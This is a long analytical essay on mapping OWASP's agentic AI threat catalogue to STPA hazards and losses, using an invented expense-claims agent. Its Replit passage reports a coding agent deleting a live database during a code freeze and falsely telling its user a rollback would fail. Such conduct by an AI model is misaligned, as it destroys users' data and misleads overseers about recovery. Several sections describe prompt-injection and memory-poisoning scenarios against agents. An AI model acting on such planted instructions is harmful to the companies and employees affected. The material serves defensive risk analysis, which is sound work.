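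The figures from the expense-claims table differ just as much, depending on what is counted. All three hazards have a link (100%), as do six of the nine entries (67%) and seven of the 27 cells (26%). A higher share of cells wouldn't in itself be an improvement, since an analyst could reach 100% by marking every cell.

A more useful report would go through the scenarios under each hazard. For H-1, it might record that testers tried three of the five attack scenarios against the payment gate and that the gate stopped two. The finance director could then see which attack still works and which ones nobody has tried.

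### What published crosswalks link

Several published crosswalks cover risks to AI agents, and most connect those risks to controls. AIUC-1 is a standard with requirements for AI agents. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (May 2026) links those requirements to the Top 10 for agents in both directions, so a company can look up either the risks its controls address or the controls relevant to a given risk. The crosswalk also lists eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and the containment of running agents.

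A link in this crosswalk means that a requirement is relevant to a risk. The company can't use the link to determine what it could lose, or whether the control would work in its own system. The eight gaps are places where one list has too little to match the other, and the company may or may not be exposed there.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and MITRE's attack catalogue, ATLAS. At this scale, a link can hardly have one precise meaning. A link to a law presumably means that a legal duty is relevant, while a link to an attack catalogue probably means that both lists describe a similar technique. This is acceptable for a directory, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend bare links for mapping many different kinds of items. But a chain of links from a law through a vulnerability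 to an attack doesn't show that the law requires a defence against that attack.

AIVSS links are more informative because they are divided into primary and secondary. OWASP states that it doesn't claim a strict one-to-one correspondence. Rogue Agents (ASI10), for example, has no category of its own in AIVSS, which treats it as a condition that emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement all fail. A second table lists the risks commonly seen at each layer of the MAESTRO model of an agent system. Those links help an engineer decide where to look, but not what to expect there.

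Joining these tables can also create false links. AIVSS gives identity impersonation as the primary category for Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). An analyst might then match identity impersonation with T9, Identity Spoofing & Impersonation, because the names are similar. This would link ASI09 to T9, although people can trust an agent too much without any impersonation.

These crosswalks are still useful after the company has done its own analysis. Once a scenario shows that T2 can lead to H-2, an engineer can look up tool misuse in the Top 10 and find requirements in AIUC-1 that may help. The engineer then has to check whether each requirement would interrupt that scenario.

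### Tagging events by source, failure and harm

Some researchers give each event several tags instead of linking two lists. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guardrail that examines an agent's whole run, including its tool calls, and uses three sets of tags. The first set covers where the risk came from, such as hidden instructions in a document. The second covers how the agent failed, such as by acting without proper confirmation. The third covers ten kinds of resulting harm, from financial loss to damaged reputations.

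There are three sets because existing lists mix different kinds of things. They often put prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side as risks, although prompt injection is a source and unauthorised access results from it. OWASP's threat catalogue has the same problem.

The tags correspond fairly well to the parts of a hazard analysis. The source is a cause in a loss scenario, the failure resembles an unsafe control action, and the harm resembles a loss. The scheme also includes failures to act and sources without an attacker, such as outdated information. It has no tag for the hazard or the context. If the agent approves a €5,000 claim without asking anyone, the tags might be "hidden instructions", "unconfirmed action" and "financial harm". They wouldn't show the company's €500 limit, which made the approval unsafe.

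The three sets are also less independent than they are meant to be. Unauthorised disclosure is a type of failure and loss of privacy is a type of harm, but one will rarely occur without the other. *AgentDoG* even classifies the example of unauthorised access in two ways, as a kind of harm in its introduction and as a way the agent behaves in the following section.

Baek and colleagues instead use tags to find out which threats researchers have tested and on what kinds of agents. Their tags usually describe a whole study. If a study has tags for two attacks and two agent designs, a reader might assume that the researchers tried all four combinations, but they may have tried only two. Baek and colleagues warn against this assumption, which is the same false join within a single record. They also point out that a missing tag for an agent design doesn't mean the threat can't arise in that design.

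Tags on single events are more useful for a crosswalk because they all refer to the same run. A recorded run in which hidden text led to a wrong payment is good evidence that T6 can lead to H-1. The analyst still has to read the record, because the tags alone don't rule out that the agent would have approved the claim anyway.

### Checking whether two analysts agree

A single analyst can't tell how much of a table reflects the system and how much reflects personal judgement. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample early to reduce individual bias. If the table is small, a second analyst can fill in all of it without seeing the first analyst's answers.

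The expense-claims table has 27 cells. Suppose the first analyst marks the seven links in the finished version and the second analyst marks eight. The company and the second analyst are both invented.

| | Second analyst marks a link | Second analyst leaves a blank |
|---|---|---|
| **First analyst marks a link** | 5 | 2 |
| **First analyst leaves a blank** | 3 | 17 |

They agree on 22 of the 27 cells (5 + 17), or 81%. This figure is misleadingly high because most cells are blank, and two people who mark a few cells at random will agree on most of the blanks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

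The first analyst marks 7/27 of the cells and the second marks 8/27. By chance, both would mark the same cell with a probability of 7/27 × 8/27, which is about 0.08. Both would leave it blank with a probability of 20/27 × 19/27, or about 0.52. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.60, and kappa is:

(0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.54

Using the exact fractions gives a kappa of 0.539, a little over halfway from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1). Similarly, both analysts marked only five of the 10 cells that at least one of them marked.

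With so few cells, kappa is not a precise measurement. If the second analyst changed a single answer, it could fall to 0.42 or rise to 0.65. The company would learn more from discussing the five disputed cells, which might turn out like this:

- **T8 and H-1 (second analyst only):** thin logs hide wrong payments. Both analysts accept this, but the first was recording only causes.
- **T3 and H-2 (second only):** the administrator's role can read every receipt. The first analyst didn't know this, so the table gains a scenario.
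- **T6 and H-2 (second only):** hidden text could make the agent email records. This is also a new scenario, and it would get T2 as a second label.
- **T7 and H-1 (first only):** the second analyst left out failures without an attacker.
- **T10 and H-1 (first only):** the second analyst blamed the reviewer for the careless approvals and didn't count the flood as a cause.

Only two of the five disputes are about how the agent works. The other three come from different ideas of what deserves a link, and the analysts could have avoided them by agreeing on the four types of claim before they started. They should also calculate kappa before they discuss their answers, because a later figure would reflect the discussion as well as their independent judgments.

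High agreement wouldn't prove the table right, because two security specialists with the same training may overlook the same scenario. It makes sense to choose a second analyst from another department. Someone from finance, for example, may know little about prompt injection but will know who can change the payment records.

### Keeping the table up to date

A crosswalk can become wrong without anyone editing it if a list it cites is renumbered. Excessive Agency, which covers agents with more freedom or access than they need, was sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. ReversingLabs reports that it moved up to third in 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth. If a table refers to "LLM06" without a year, readers may therefore look up a risk about excessive use of resources when the table's author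 meant an agent with too much power, and they would see no sign of the error in the table.

The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. It also renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" and widened it to include any background text that users aren't meant to see. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's release (2026) that this was the first edition to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. Because the list is a ranking, new incidents will probably change the order again. The threat catalogue is more stable, since its numbers don't express a ranking and version 1.1 added its two new entries at the end, as T16 and T17.

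Set relations are useful here because they are meant for comparing two versions of a list. The analyst first decides how each new entry relates to the old one, and can then tell which cells to recheck.

| New entry compared with the old one | Existing links | Blank cells |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Keep | Keep |
| Broader | Keep | Check again |
| Narrower | Check again | Keep |
| Partly overlapping | Check again | Check again |

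A link that claims a cause needs only one supporting scenario, so it still holds if the catalogue entry becomes broader. A blank cell means that the analyst found no scenario under the old entry, but the broader entry may include one. For example, when "system prompt leakage" is broadened to "hidden context exposure", its links can stay but its blank cells need checking. If an entry becomes narrower, its links need checking instead.

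Entirely new items are simpler. A new threat entry adds three cells to the expense-claims table, one for each hazard, and a new hazard adds nine. Changes to the agent matter just as much. If the company gives the agent a new tool, the analyst should recheck the blank cells, and if the agent loses access to customer records, the T2 scenario may no longer be possible.

So that links can be checked, each row should record the catalogue's version, the entry's number and title, the type of claim, the reason for it, and the date of the last check. A copy of the entry's text is also worth keeping, because a publisher can change the wording without changing the number.

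### Language models that draft and trace an analysis

Filling in these tables is slow, and several groups have tried giving the work to language models. The study closest to the task of linking is *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which hazards lead to which losses, using 75 hazard-loss pairs from five examples in the STPA handbook. The model found every link in the handbook's examples. Between 50% and 100% of the links it proposed were in the handbook, depending on the example.

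Some of the extra links were correct. In the radiation therapy example, one hazard is that someone other than the patient receives radiation, and one loss is physical injury to a patient or non-patient. The handbook clearly should link the two, but it doesn't. The method's developers missed this link in their own teaching example, which is a good argument for a second reader of any kind.

Finding every link is limited evidence of accuracy, because a tool that marks every pair as a link can't miss one. The published figures imply that the model did this in the military aviation example, where it marked all 21 pairs and the handbook had 19 of them. Marking every pair does little harm where nearly every hazard leads to nearly every loss, but in the expense-claims table it would have produced 27 marked cells instead of seven.

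Raeisdanaei and colleagues also had the model write new material for the handbook's aircraft brake example. Annotators rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. The rating for loss scenarios looks generous, because the prompt included hazards from unrelated systems and the annotators accepted all 22 scenarios linked to them, including one about a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The model may also have seen the handbook in training. In earlier studies that the paper summarises, about half of the output or less was correct.

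*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool that restricts what the model can leave out. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and form of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. But the model also drafts the list of controllers and commands, and a short list produces few slots. Across five models, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183.

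Comparing such results is difficult. When Tetteh and colleagues matched analyses by identifier, the tool reported total disagreement wherever two models had used different names for the same controller. They switched to comparing the words in each item, and found that comparing by meaning would have matched many more items. Two human analysts would have the same problem if each wrote their own list of hazards, so the agreement check above gives both the same grid.

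Their results also give reason to be cautious about automatic coverage scores. They gave the tool written rules for a good analysis and searched its output for keywords that represent eight safety principles. The analysis matched six of the eight principles with no rules and three with the full set. An earlier run had suggested that stronger rules raised the score, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions, and they attribute most of the remaining variation to noise. On a separate set of 20 trick requests, the main group of rules clearly improved the tool's behaviour, but the keyword score did not reflect this improvement.

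Better models do help. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of stronger models found all eight principles and a weaker pair found three. GPT-4o is now old, so current models would probably make fewer of the mistakes in the 2025 study. But neither study tested links between a threat catalogue and hazards. These are harder to judge than links between hazards and losses because whether a threat leads to a hazard depends on the details of the particular system.

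For now, a language model is best used on the blank cells. The analyst can give it the control structure and ask for a scenario for each blank, with a cause, component, action and context. A person then checks every step against the real system and discards the scenarios that can't happen. Reading extra suggestions takes some time, but missing a scenario may do the company much more harm. If the model helped to draft the table, it shouldn't also serve as the second analyst in the agreement check, because it would probably repeat its own mistakes.

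## Threat entries that reach no defined loss

Three rows of the expense-claims table are still blank: Repudiation & Untraceability (T8), Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) and Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems (T13). A blank row could mean that the attack can't happen, that another department deals with it, or that the analyst ran out of time. Whoever inherits the table needs to know which, so the analyst should work out and record why each entry is unmapped.

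### Five explanations and how to test them

There are five likely explanations, and more than one can hold for the same entry.

| Explanation | Test | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the component that the threat attacks | Look for the component in the running system | Not applicable, with the change that would reopen the question |
| The effect falls outside the system boundary | Ask whether the system's designers have any control over the last harmful action | Excluded, with the name of the person responsible, or a wider boundary |
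| The entry hides or prolongs a hazard that has another cause | Remove the threat and see whether the hazard still occurs | A note on the hazard, naming the check that the threat defeats |
| The list of losses is incomplete | Suppose the attack succeeds but no listed hazard occurs, and ask whether any stakeholder would object | A new loss and hazard, or the reason for refusing them |
| The entry is too vague to map | Try to write a scenario with a cause, component, agent action and context | Unresolved, with the missing fact and who will find it |

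Software suppliers already record decisions of this kind. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a format for stating whether a known flaw affects a product. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation", and there are five standard reasons for "not affected". One is that the product doesn't contain the faulty component. For example, a flaw in the Java library Log4j can't affect a product that contains no Java. Another is that the product contains the faulty code but never runs it. CISA adds that readers may reject the supplier's claim.

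One of the five reasons does not carry over to a crosswalk. A supplier may report "not affected" because built-in protections block the attack and neither the attacker nor the user can switch them off. In STPA, an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard might catch it. Suppose the company left T6 blank because its payment gate blocks high-value claims that no reviewer has approved. If somebody later proposed removing the gate to save money, the table would not show that it was the company's only protection against T6.

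"Not applicable" is also a stronger claim about a threat entry than about a single software flaw, because an entry covers a whole family of attacks. OWASP's six questions are a quick way to start, but answering "no" doesn't always rule out a threat. For example, the question about stored memory leads to T1, Memory Poisoning, but the definition of T1 includes short-term memory. In one scenario, an attacker spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent loses track of the earlier ones and fails to notice an attempt to gain administrator access. An agent that stores nothing between sessions could be more exposed to this attack, because it has no record of the earlier requests.

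Harm to someone outside the system boundary can still belong in the analysis, because Leveson and Thomas allow losses to involve things that the system's designers don't control. The usual mistake is to judge by where the victim is. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies a threat modelling method that starts from harm to a business to the case of a developer who runs an online booking platform with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. One harm it lists is an attacker using the agent's messages to trick customers into giving up their passwords. The customers are outside the system, but the agent sends the messages, and the developer can restrict what it sends.

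Vague entries are the hardest to deal with. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T12, an attacker creates artificial disagreements among agents until the system becomes unreliable. That could delay valid claims, let bad ones through or do neither. If the analyst can write a plausible scenario for two different hazards, the entry needs two rows. If nobody can write one, the row should be marked "unresolved" rather than "not applicable". Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction in their registry of agent incidents. Where sources don't report how safeguards performed, as in 390 of the 487 records, they treat this as unknown instead of assuming that there were no safeguards.

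An "out of scope" label needs an explanation, because people use the phrase for different decisions. Kumar and colleagues mark 36 records as out of scope of OWASP's Top 10 for agents, mostly because the system involved was not generative AI. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* uses "out of scope" to mean only that its tests don't include an attack, so a company could still be fully exposed to that attack.

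### Erased logs and false reports

In OWASP's expense-claims example for T8, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions from the logs. For T12, the attacker exploits badly configured communication between agents to produce fake reconciliation reports, which hide unauthorised withdrawals. (Reconciliation means comparing a company's own records with the bank's.)

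The earlier system description mentioned only one agent, so an analyst working from it could mark both entries "not applicable". Suppose the analyst instead checks the running system and finds two more agents, one that logs every payment and one that writes a monthly reconciliation report. The expenses team runs both, so they belong inside the boundary, and the first two explanations do not apply.

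The attacks in these entries could hide a hazard. Erasing the log (T8) stops the company from noticing H-1 (the system pays a claim that breaks policy), and the false reports under T12 stop it from noticing the withdrawals, but neither attack causes the event it hides. The analyst can therefore record T8 and T12 as threats to the constraint that the company must detect wrong payments and try to recover the money.

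Doing so also helps in choosing countermeasures. For T8, OWASP recommends cryptographically signed, immutable logs, which would stop the logging agent from deleting a payment. For T12, it recommends authenticating messages between agents, which would expose a forged message but wouldn't help if the attacker tricked the reporting agent itself, because the false report would then come from the right agent. The finance department could avoid this problem by downloading the statement directly from the bank.

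The other possibility is that the list of losses is incomplete. Suppose every payment in March was correct, but the attacker deletes the records for the month anyway. The company has paid nobody without entitlement, disclosed no private data and repaid its staff on time. None of its three losses has occurred, yet the finance director, who has to sign the annual accounts, would certainly object. The company therefore adds a loss and a hazard:

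- **L-4:** Failure to keep true financial records
- **H-4:** The records do not match the payments

H-4 leads to L-4 if the accounts fall due before anyone corrects the records. The two are close, as H-3 and L-3 are, but the company has time to act between them. The wording of L-4 follows the handbook's rule that a loss should not mention a component or cause. "Loss of log integrity" would break that rule, and a company could avoid that loss and still publish false accounts based on an intact log.

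Both explanations are correct here, and each calls for a different safeguard. A weekly comparison with the bank's statement would uncover a hidden payment, but it couldn't restore the receipts and approvals that the attacker deleted. A backup would restore them, but the company could still miss the fraud.

The new hazard also affects an entry that already had a link. In the T3 example, the attacker gets an administrator's role for the agent, which OWASP says enables unauthorised system changes as well as fraud. If that role can edit payment records, the attacker could have the agent reduce the recorded amount of a payment already sent. T3 therefore leads to H-4 as well as H-1. An analyst who skipped mapped entries would miss this link, so the analyst needs to check every entry against each new hazard.

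### The payroll agent outside the boundary

In the example for T13, a compromised HR agent uses its permissions in the payroll system to grant fraudulent salary increases, which trigger fraudulent payments. This agent was not part of the expense-claims system, and the analyst has to decide whether it should be.

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses, so the boundary can move. If the HR department runs its own agent and pays salaries through its own software, the expenses team can't prevent the fraud, and the analyst can exclude it with a note such as this:

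*T13 (version 1.1): excluded. The expenses team controls neither the HR agent nor salary payments. The head of payroll has accepted responsibility for this threat. Check again if payroll starts using the expenses payment system.*

The third sentence matters most, because if the head of payroll has never heard of T13, the company has no defence against it, even though it has a document that suggests it does. The handbook's advice to document any losses that the analysis explicitly excludes also makes sense here, although the company still cares about losing money and is excluding only one way of losing it.

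The exclusion is harder to defend if salaries go through the same payment system as expense claims. The last harmful action, the payment, then happens inside the boundary, and the expenses team could do something about it. In that case the company should widen the boundary to include the HR agent. It also has to reword H-1, because a salary isn't a claim:

*H-1: The system makes a payment that company policy does not allow.*

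L-1, money paid without entitlement, can stay as it is. The five existing links to H-1 can also stay, because paying a bad claim still counts as a forbidden payment. The new wording also covers the withdrawals in the T12 example, although the false reports still only hide them. T13 doesn't need a link to H-4, because the payroll records accurately show the higher salary that was paid, even though that payment should not have been made.

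Widening the boundary for one row takes a lot of work. The HR agent may also be able to add employees, change bank details and stop salaries, and the analyst has to check each command against the four forms of unsafe control action. Some will lead to new hazards, such as an employee not receiving a salary. A company that doesn't have time for this is better off with an exclusion and a named person than with a wider boundary that nobody has analysed.

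### The table with a fourth loss

If the company adds L-4 and widens the boundary, the three blank rows and the new scenario for T3 each need an unsafe control action.

| ID | Controller | What the controller does | Context | Hazard | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U6 | Logging agent | Deletes a payment record | The payment has gone out | H-4 | T8 |
| U7 | Reporting agent | Issues a reconciliation report | The report leaves out withdrawals | H-4 | T12 |
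| U8 | Expenses agent | Changes the amount in a payment record | The payment went out at the original amount | H-4 | T3 |
| U9 | HR agent | Raises a salary | Nobody with the authority to do so has approved the increase | H-1 | T13 |

The second version of the mapping table combines these with the seven earlier links. Each filled cell gives the unsafe action through which the entry leads to the hazard.

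| Entry | H-1: Forbidden payment | H-2: Records reach unauthorised recipients | H-3: Valid claim unpaid past its deadline | H-4: Records do not match payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | U1 | | | |
| T2 | | U3 | | |
| T3 | U2 | | | U8 |
| T6 | U2 | | | |
| T7 | U1 | | | |
| T8 | | | | U6 |
| T10 | U4 | | U5 | |
| T12 | | | | U7 |
| T13 | U9 | | | |

The table now has 11 links in 36 cells: six to H-1, one each to H-2 and H-3, and three to H-4. Each link stands for a claim that the threat can cause the hazard. T8 and T12 can also hide H-1, and the company records this in its notes on H-1 so that nobody counts it as a cause.

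All nine entries now have at least one link, up from six. This does not make the agents safer, because the company has changed only its description of them. But the finance director can now see a loss that was missing from the list and three attacks that could cause it.

### Whether a security breach is itself a loss

Security specialists usually aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which means keeping it private, correct and accessible. If any breach of these properties counted as a loss, very few threat entries would be unmapped. T1, for example, would lead to a loss by definition, because false data in the agent's memory is a breach of integrity.

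*System Security*, an article by Winstead, Chan and Willett in an online guide to systems engineering, comes close to this view. It defines security as freedom from conditions that may lead to the loss of assets, meaning anything of value, and gives loss of an asset's integrity as an example of an unacceptable consequence. A practical argument for this view is that once a stranger has a copy of the customer records, the company can't control what happens next, so it makes little sense to wait for a customer to suffer before counting a loss.

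The STPA handbook is closer to this position than its safety origins might suggest. Its eight sample losses include the loss of sensitive information and the loss of power generation, which are failures of confidentiality and availability. None of the eight concerns false data, so the handbook gives the least guidance on integrity.

A useful test is to ask whether any stakeholder would still object if events stopped with the breach.

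The first is a poisoned memory that the agent never reads. An attacker plants the statement "receipts are optional for taxis", but somebody deletes it before any taxi claim comes in. No loss has occurred, because nobody has received money they weren't entitled to and no employee has reason to complain. Kumar and colleagues wouldn't classify this as memory poisoning, because they require the corrupted material to affect the agent's later reasoning, planning or use of tools. Their rule is sensible for past incidents but too lenient for a hazard analysis, since a taxi claim could arrive while the statement is still in memory. CISA similarly warns that an attacker may find a way to make a product run code it otherwise never runs. The false statement is therefore a possible cause of H-1, and T1 keeps its link.

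Cleaning the memory costs money. Van hamme and colleagues rate "long-term memory poisoned" as a moderate impact, which on their scale means that recovery takes effort and additional resources. But the company would have similar costs after almost any attack. If it wants to count them, it could add one loss for the expense of recovery instead of a separate one for memory.

A false statement that nobody acts on is harder to classify. Suppose the agent tells an employee that the company pays up to €300 a night for a hotel when the limit is €200, but the employee stays with a friend and never books a room. It's hard to find anyone who lost anything. If the false statement is instead a reconciliation report that sits unread in a folder, the finance director would object even if nobody had relied on it yet, because the company has to keep true accounts. Both are breaches of integrity, but only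 the second could lead to a loss that the company has defined.

The last case is missing logs for an agent that did nothing wrong. This would hardly matter to someone who uses an agent to sort holiday photographs, but it might matter a great deal to a bank. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T8, a company in a regulated industry has incomplete records and can't show whether its agent's decisions followed the rules, which exposes it to legal risk even if every decision was correct. An employee could also be harmed if the missing log was the only evidence that someone else had submitted a fraudulent claim under their name.

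A breach is therefore a loss only if some stakeholder values the property for its own sake, as somebody usually does for private data. Kumar and colleagues count it as real harm that Microsoft's Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories and working passwords or keys from its cache, and they don't require evidence that anyone misused them. By contrast, they count a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data as a demonstrated capability, because researchers showed that the attack worked but no source documented harm to a customer.

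The expense-claims table is stricter still, because L-2 occurs only if the recipient opens the records. A company whose customers object to their data being sent at all could reasonably count disclosure as the loss, which would change the definition of L-2 but none of the links.

Whether an outage leads to a defined loss depends even more on circumstances. If the expenses agent stops working on a Sunday night and is back by Monday morning, every claim can still meet its deadline. Van hamme and colleagues rate an interruption of the booking platform's database as high impact because the website, the payment software and the reports all use it. How much an interruption matters depends on who is waiting for the service, which the analyst has to find out from the stakeholders.

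### Inventing losses and discarding entries

One bad way for an analyst to fill blank rows is to invent a loss for each entry, such as "corrupted memory" for T1, "misused tools" for T2 and "compromised privileges" for T3. Every row then has a link, but linking memory poisoning to corrupted memory only restates the threat and doesn't tell the company what harm could follow.

Even careful analysts sometimes list impacts without stating the loss. Van hamme and colleagues start from harm to the business, and their method requires a concrete harm for each impact. Most of the nine impacts they list meet this requirement, such as corrupted booking or invoice records. But they also list "long-term memory poisoned" and "security controls weakened via config change" without stating what the developer would lose. The second entry also includes a cause.

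Inventing losses to fit threat entries causes double counting and makes the list of losses harder for stakeholders to rank. If a false statement in the agent's memory leads to a wrong payment of €5,000, the company would count the corrupted memory as a second loss on top of the money. A finance director can compare late repayments with a data leak, but probably can't judge how much a corrupted memory matters without knowing what it would lead to.

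To check a proposed loss, the analyst describes it to a stakeholder who has never seen the catalogue and asks why it would matter. If the answer is a loss already on the list, the proposed loss is only a step towards it. Corrupted memory matters because the company might pay the wrong claims, which is L-1. False accounts (L-4) matter because the company has a duty to keep true ones, and no other loss on the list covers that duty. L-4 also has many causes outside the catalogue, such as a failed disk or a clerk who types €45 instead of €54.

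The other way to get rid of a blank row is to delete it. The first version of the expense-claims table would then have had six entries, all mapped, and would have looked complete. The company would also have missed four of the 11 links in the second version, including the one from T3 to H-4, which it found only because T8 and T12 didn't fit.

Deleting a row is usually worse than forcing a link to a loss, because a reviewer can strike out an invented loss but can't question a row that isn't there. Forced links also do harm, though. When Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA tool analyse itself, one hazard it listed was that items might have missing or incorrect links. Reviewers then can't detect gaps in coverage or items that nobody has justified. Keeping the row, with the loss left blank and a written reason, avoids both problems and takes the analyst a few minutes.

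Sometimes the stakeholders will consider a new loss and reject it. For instance, an employee might ask the company to count wrongful accusation as a loss, and the managers might reply that the disciplinary procedure already deals with it. The managers may be wrong, but somebody has to decide what the analysis will cover. The record should include who proposed the loss, who rejected it and why. If a colleague is later dismissed because of claims that someone else submitted, the company will know that it considered the possibility and who decided to leave it out.

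## Losses that no threat entry reaches

A mapping table can miss losses in two ways. A hazard may have no threat entry, or it may have entries for only some of its causes. The second gap is harder to notice because the hazard's column isn't empty. In the second version of the table for the expense-claims agent, all nine threat entries lead to a hazard and all four hazards have at least one entry, so only the second of these gaps could remain.

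### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools: one lists all events with their details, one changes an event and one sends email. In the paper's example, a user books a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment.

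No attacker took part, and no tool malfunctioned. The user approved the change of time but not the wording of the email.

An analyst using OWASP's catalogue would probably find a version of this leak that involves an attacker. Under T2, hidden instructions make an office assistant send private data to an outsider in a calendar invitation. The analyst would then link T2 to the hazard that private details reach someone with no right to see them, and the hazard would look covered. But a filter for hidden instructions would not flag an appointment that the user typed in.

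Doshi and colleagues anticipate the problem by using an adapted form of STPA. As in standard STPA, they derive the losses from what each group of stakeholders values. They then turn the important losses into requirements, and the requirements into rules that software can check.

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | No email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
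| Other attendees | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | After each change to an event, the agent must email every attendee once |

The first rule keeps the details of an event private from anyone who isn't attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, so the agent couldn't get around the rule by writing "a clinic visit" instead of the details. The user can still authorise a disclosure.

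The two rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that would block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. If the agent has to list events to find a clash, it could then never notify anyone, and the attendees would suffer the second loss. A milder option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

To test the approach, Doshi and colleagues described the agent's steps, tools and messages in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's software searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email. With the policies in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

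This result applies to an abstract model. Doshi and colleagues haven't yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls, or measured how often users would have to confirm something. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a tool labels the medical appointment "public", a program that enforces the rules perfectly will let the email through. The search also can't reveal a loss that nobody has turned into a rule.

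### The Replit deletion and its place in the catalogue

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a code freeze, which should have prevented any change to the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version wouldn't work.

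Lemkin recovered the data and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had succeeded, although the OECD's incident monitor entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent. The agent had just been wrong about the rollback, and its explanation that it had "panicked" isn't good evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

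OWASP adds that the agent had hallucinated a fake database. It blames poor separation of test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and unvalidated prompts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed about the separation, writing that an agent in development had deleted production data. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the company began separating development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

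OWASP files the incident under Supply Chain Compromise (T17), although none of these causes is a supply chain attack and both of OWASP's definitions of T17 refer to attackers. If the incident counts because Replit was Lemkin's supplier and its agent was a harmful component, which is the best defence of the choice, then any faulty product counts too. Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) is closer, because its definition mentions false information that leads to destructive use of tools, but it also describes an attack. OWASP doesn't explain its choice, but its catalogue lists attacks and has no obvious category for accidents.

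The label affects which safeguards a reader finds. For T17, OWASP recommends digital signatures and lists of components, which would only have confirmed that Lemkin was using the genuine Replit agent. It also recommends sandboxes, which could have helped.

An STPA analyst could describe the incident without deciding whether it was an attack. One unsafe control action is that the agent deletes live data during a freeze. Separate databases would prevent this whether the command came from a hallucination, a hidden instruction or a typing error. Another is that the user doesn't start a rollback while the data is still recoverable, possibly because of the agent's false report. Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him. A safer design would show whether a backup exists without relying on the agent.

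### Two late payments without an attacker

In the expense-claims table, the only entry linked to H-3 (a valid claim stays unpaid past its deadline) is T10, the flood of review requests. But a badly printed receipt can also cause this hazard. Suppose an employee claims €71 for a taxi and the agent misreads the faint figure on the receipt as €11. The amounts don't match, so the agent asks for a correct receipt. The employee is travelling and takes two weeks to reply with a copy of the same receipt. The agent misreads it again and sends another request. By the time somebody looks at the claim, the 20-working-day deadline has passed.

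This is U5, a decision that comes too late. The safeguards against T10 wouldn't have helped, because a €71 claim never enters the review queue. The company could instead have the agent pass a claim to a person after two failed readings.

The second case needs a command that lasts for some time, which the earlier list of unsafe control actions didn't include. Suppose the company now lets the agent suspend all payments to an employee while it queries one of their claims. The suspension lasts for as long as the agent keeps it active. Applying STPA's fourth form, the analyst asks what happens if it ends too soon or lasts too long. If it ends too soon, the system may pay a claim that breaks policy (H-1). If it lasts too long, the result is a new unsafe control action:

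*U10: The expenses agent keeps a payee suspended after the query is settled, while the payee has an approved claim waiting (H-3).*

An ordinary cause would be that the finance department settles the query by telephone and nobody updates the record the agent reads. The agent then acts correctly on outdated information.

None of OWASP's nine examples for the expense-claims agent would lead an analyst to U10, a suspension that lasts too long. The attackers in those examples want to take money or records, or to hide what has happened. An attacker might well want a suspension to end early, but few would profit from prolonging one. Once U10 is on the list, the analyst can invent a malicious version, such as a false note in the agent's memory that the query is still open, but the idea comes from the unsafe action rather than the memory poisoning entry.

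| Cause of H-3 | Unsafe action | Threat entry |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker floods the reviewer with requests | U5 | T10 |
| The agent keeps misreading a receipt | U5 | None |
| Nobody tells the agent that a query is settled | U10 | None |

The company could catch all three with an alarm on the fifteenth working day, but only if the alarm covers every unpaid claim. An alarm for undecided claims would miss the suspended employee's claim, which is already approved. Someone who knew only about the flood could easily have chosen the alarm for undecided claims.

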